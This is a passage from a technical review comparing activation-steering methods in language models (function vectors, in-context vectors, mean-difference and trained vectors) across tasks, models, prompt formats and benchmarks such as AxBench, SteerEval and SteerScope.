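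Sentiment flip is the only one of Nadaf's tasks that resembles a behavioral one. Nadaf counts a task as working if its average accuracy exceeds 0.10. By the averages in the table above, sentiment flip passes on three of the six models: both Gemma models and the instruction-tuned Llama. A later table in the appendix lists higher scores, above 0.10 on five models. Nadaf also labels these as averages over templates, but they appear to be scores for the best template. For the Llama base model, that table lists 0.14, which matches its best single template, while its average is 0.068.

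The low scores are weak evidence about whether mean-difference vectors can change tone. With five examples in the prompt, the models still scored no higher than 0.05, so they could barely do the task as Nadaf set and scored it. The scoring seems to check the output for the expected words, which would fail most good rewrites.

### What a single direction has to contain

Brumley and colleagues doubted that a single vector drawn from the whole network would contain the detailed mechanism for a precise task. But the vector may only need to trigger a mechanism already in the weights, as Todd and colleagues concluded about function vectors.

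Nadaf's results support this view. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to its intermediate activations to show which words they point toward. For country-capital on the Llama base model, the right answer was among the lens's top ten words at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Yet adding the best template's vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. Even after steering, the answer was hardly detectable with the lens in the intermediate layers. Applied to the vectors themselves, the lens mostly gave fragments such as "deo" and "aday", even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. The vector seems to act as an instruction that later layers carry out. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, however, steering often made the answer readable in the intermediate layers, so the mechanism may differ between model families.

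How a vector is made may also be a poor guide to which components it acts through. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them from a model's activations. The trained vectors were more accurate than extracted ones and worked at any layer. Yang and colleagues found that these vectors act mainly through downstream attention heads, and that a small subset of those heads matters most. A vector made without searching for heads can therefore still depend on a few of them.

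## How reliable the vectors are across prompts and models

Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither type of vector can yet replace in-context learning in general, and that both have more serious limits than earlier work suggested. They think inconsistent testing can hide these limits, so they call for a shared benchmark that covers very different tasks and several kinds of prompt.

A vector that works well on average in one experiment may fail on another model or in a new prompt format. It may also shift the output in the wrong direction for some inputs, or make the output worse in other ways. These problems need separate tests, which researchers have mostly run on different kinds of vectors, so the evidence about function vectors and in-context vectors is uneven.

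### Other models

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. All 11 tasks were functional: antonyms, past tense, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. For each model and task, they compared the model's accuracy with the vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows in how many model-task pairs the vector recovered a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

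| Fraction of five-example accuracy recovered | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings left the function vector unscaled and used at most 16 heads in smaller models and 64 in larger ones. The search covered up to 1,024 heads and a range of strengths. A task vector replaces the residual stream at one layer with the one recorded on a prompt that contains examples.

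Even these figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues always kept the best layer and, after the search, the best combination of settings, apparently judged on the same 50 test words. When hundreds of combinations are tried on 50 words, some will score well by chance, so anyone who had to fix the settings in advance should expect less than 52%.

The number of heads needed also varied. On Mistral 7B v0.3, the country-capital vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's total. In Brumley and colleagues' experiment, a few heads had a large effect on this task, so whether a few heads are enough seems to depend on the model as well as the task. Translation out of English also tended to need more heads (64 or 128) than translation into English.

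Da Silva and colleagues' success with larger strengths may be compatible with the incoherent text that Brumley and colleagues got, because Da Silva and colleagues scored only the most probable next token. A vector at eight times its natural size could produce the right first word, then nonsense, and still pass their test. Opiełka and colleagues, who also varied the strength, likewise measured the probability of the next token.

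Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, including the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size and the type of attention. They found no clear pattern, so there is currently no way to tell from a model's specifications whether function vectors will work on it.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested mean-difference vectors, which are closely related to in-context vectors, but did not test in-context vectors themselves. They used two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which concern a model's personality or attitudes. Datasets that were easy to steer on one model tended to be easy on the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), and Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends mostly on the dataset. This is more encouraging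 than the function-vector results, but two models are a small sample, and a rank correlation can be high even when one model responds much more weakly than the other.

### Individual inputs

Average scores can hide inputs on which a vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Each question in Tan and colleagues' datasets offers two answers, and only one of them, $y_+$, shows the target behavior. They measured the model's preference for it as

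$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. If $m$ tends to fall as the vector gets stronger, the input is "anti-steerable". In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. This does not mean that the model gave the wrong answer on half of them, since an input whose $m$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5 still gets the desired answer.

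Some of the variation came from how the answers were labeled. On some datasets, the vector worked better when the desired answer was labeled A, and on others when it was labeled B. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the training data, so balancing them is not enough to prevent this bias.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 of these datasets. Steering moved about a third of all inputs in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. They also found two properties of the training data that predict which datasets steering will work well on.

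Directional agreement is how closely the activation differences from individual training pairs line up with their average, which is the steering vector. In an invented example, three pairs give the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which points in roughly the same direction as all three. If the differences were (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0), the average would be (0.33, 0.67). The cosine similarity between this average and the third difference is −0.45, so adding the average would move inputs like the third one in the wrong direction. Braun and colleagues found that datasets with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

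The other property is separability, measured by projecting the activations onto the line through the positive and negative averages. On datasets where steering worked well, the positive and negative activations formed separate clusters along this line, while on the others they overlapped. Both properties can be measured before steering the model, so they are useful as a quick check.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to using a linear shift to steer behaviors that the model represents non-linearly. The measurements fit that explanation, but they would also fit a dataset that mixes several distinct behaviors, each with its own direction. Tan and colleagues raise this possibility for the behaviors they could not steer. Comparing non-linear steering methods on the same datasets would help distinguish between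 these explanations.

Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 randomly chosen training samples differed widely from one another, while those made from 200 to 500 were almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.99). If the in-context vectors for sentiment came from only a few pairs, this may explain why they varied so much with the choice of reviews.

Braun and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to function vectors but did not test this. The transfer is not straightforward, because a function vector has no training differences to check for agreement. Their results also come only from multiple-choice questions, so they do not establish how often steering backfires when a model writes freely.

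### New prompt formats

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behavior. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked well on the altered ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the effects were weaker on average. Several researchers from these studies have argued that testing a vector in a few contexts could be an easy way to tell whether it will work more generally.

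That advice is reasonable, with two qualifications. Tan and colleagues found that vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, but people often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do, where transfer tends to be worse. The added instructions also didn't change the multiple-choice format, so the correlations provide little evidence about transfer to other types of question.

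Opiełka and colleagues made that larger change by presenting seven concepts, such as antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same question type.

Vectors for the same concept could share a component even though they are nearly orthogonal across question types. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part with length 3 and a concept part with length 1, and that all the different parts are at right angles to one another. Two vectors with the same format and different concepts would have a cosine similarity of 9/10, and two with the same concept and different formats would have 1/10. The second pair would have identical concept parts, but their longer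 format parts would keep the similarity low. This is only an illustration, but it is consistent with Opiełka and colleagues' view that function vectors mix the concept with the format.

They used a different test to choose heads, looking for vectors that contain less of the format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and gave the head a high score if its outputs were similar for prompts with the same concept, whatever the format. The sum of the top heads' outputs is a "concept vector". Most of the heads chosen this way were not the ones with large causal effects. Among the top 20 of each kind, four heads overlapped in Qwen 2.5 7B and at most one in each of the other three models.

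The comparison of the two kinds of vector used prompts that mixed examples of a concept with examples of English-to-French translation. Given "salty" after a mixture of antonyms and translations, Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to the start of the French translation and only 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability from adding an antonym vector.

| Prompts that produced the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
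|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start a multiple-choice answer, while the concept vectors favored the English antonym every time. Across all concepts, however, concept vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and they had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a concept vector can strengthen a task already present in the prompt but cannot start one. It is therefore a poor substitute for in-context learning, despite its consistency.

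The type of answer may explain why these results seem to conflict with the good transfer that Todd and colleagues found in natural text and Nadaf found between templates. Both of those studies changed the wording around the query but kept the type of answer. The next word should be the antonym whether the prompt is "The opposite of X is" or a question with the letter A below it, but in a multiple-choice prompt the model should produce a bracket and a letter. Opiełka and colleagues accordingly describe function vectors as portable "within families of prompts".

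Nadaf's vectors may have had another advantage, because subtracting the activations on prompts with the same template should have removed much of the format part. If so, mean-difference vectors should also transfer better than function vectors between question types, which would be useful to test.

Low cosine similarity alone is a poor sign that a vector will fail. Braun and colleagues made mean-difference vectors with seven types of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples and some without. Vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but steered about equally well on the same test questions. Opiełka and colleagues' results from using function vectors are therefore stronger evidence against them than the cosine similarities between the vectors.

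### Strength and sudden changes

The effect of a vector need not grow smoothly with its strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026) models in-context learning and steering as changes in a language model's belief that a concept applies. Steering changes the initial belief, and examples in the prompt add evidence. The two effects add up on a logarithmic scale.

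A rough calculation shows why this can produce sudden changes. Suppose the natural logarithm of the odds of a behavior starts at −6, which is a probability of 0.2%, and each unit of strength adds 2. The first unit raises the probability to only 1.8%, so someone who stopped there would think the vector was useless. The second unit raises it to 12%, the third to 50%, and the fourth to 88%.

This account predicted the models' behavior well across a range of steering strengths and numbers of examples. It may help explain why weak in-context vectors often had no noticeable effect, although it doesn't explain why strong ones made the text incoherent. It also implies that the right strength depends on the prompt, because a prompt that already contains evidence for the behavior needs less steering.

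### Side effects and the comparison with prompting

Brumley and colleagues left instructions out of their test prompts, so their results don't show whether a vector works better than simply asking the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made that comparison for 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The model had to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

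$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A vector therefore gets no credit for forcing the concept into an answer that ignores the question.

Prompting scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.239 for mean-difference vectors and 0.543 for the best steering vector, which Wu and colleagues had trained for the purpose. Increasing the strength made the answers less relevant with every method. The concepts came from automatic labels for features inside the Gemma models, and many concern particular words rather than broad behaviors. This may have put mean-difference vectors at a disadvantage.

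In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated broad targets from narrow ones. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language, each at three levels. For example, the model might have to sound enthusiastic at the first level, use celebratory emphasis at the second, and include the word "hooray" at the third. The table gives scores for Gemma 2 9B on a scale of 0 to 4. These are again harmonic means, averaged over the three areas.

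| | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

On broad targets, the mean-difference vector matched the prompt, except on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where it came close. On those two models, a prompt with three examples did clearly better than both the vector and the original prompt. On exact wording, the mean-difference vector did no better than the unsteered model.

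This resembles the pattern that Brumley and colleagues found for in-context vectors, but the narrow targets are not functional tasks, which require a rule for turning an input into an output. Including "hooray" somewhere in an answer requires no such rule, and Nadaf showed that mean-difference vectors can handle many tasks that do. The failure may have more to do with placing one specific word in a long text than with precision in general.

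One reason that prompting works better may be that it acts unevenly. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations on the same answer with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore trained an intervention that calculates a separate strength for each token:

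$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \max(0,\; h \cdot w + b)\, z$$

Here $h$ is the activation before steering, $z$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. Training determines $w$, $b$ and $z$. The best versions compared favorably with prompting on AxBench, so the large gap Wu and colleagues found does not apply to every steering method.

However, AxBench measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models with SteerScope, a set of 15 measures that includes general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. No activation-based method expressed the target more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. On the 9B model, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts at every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss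 of 0.12 on the normalized side-effect measures.

Side effects also grew when the prompts changed. The researchers made the vectors with English data and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often remained, but relevance and fluency declined further. A test that only checks whether the target behavior appears in a new setting would miss this decline.

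Most of these comparisons tune the steering strength before the final test. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) instead fixes one setting for each method and checks whether it still works under changed conditions. This is closer to how someone would use a vector in practice. It would be a hard test for in-context vectors, which needed a different strength for each task.

AxBench, SteerEval and SteerScope have brought behavioral steering much closer to having standard tests, and all three include mean-difference vectors. Their main tests don't include function vectors or functional tasks such as antonyms or capitals. Da Silva and colleagues test function vectors on many models, but not on behavioral tasks. The shared benchmark that Brumley and colleagues wanted would have to combine these two kinds of testing.
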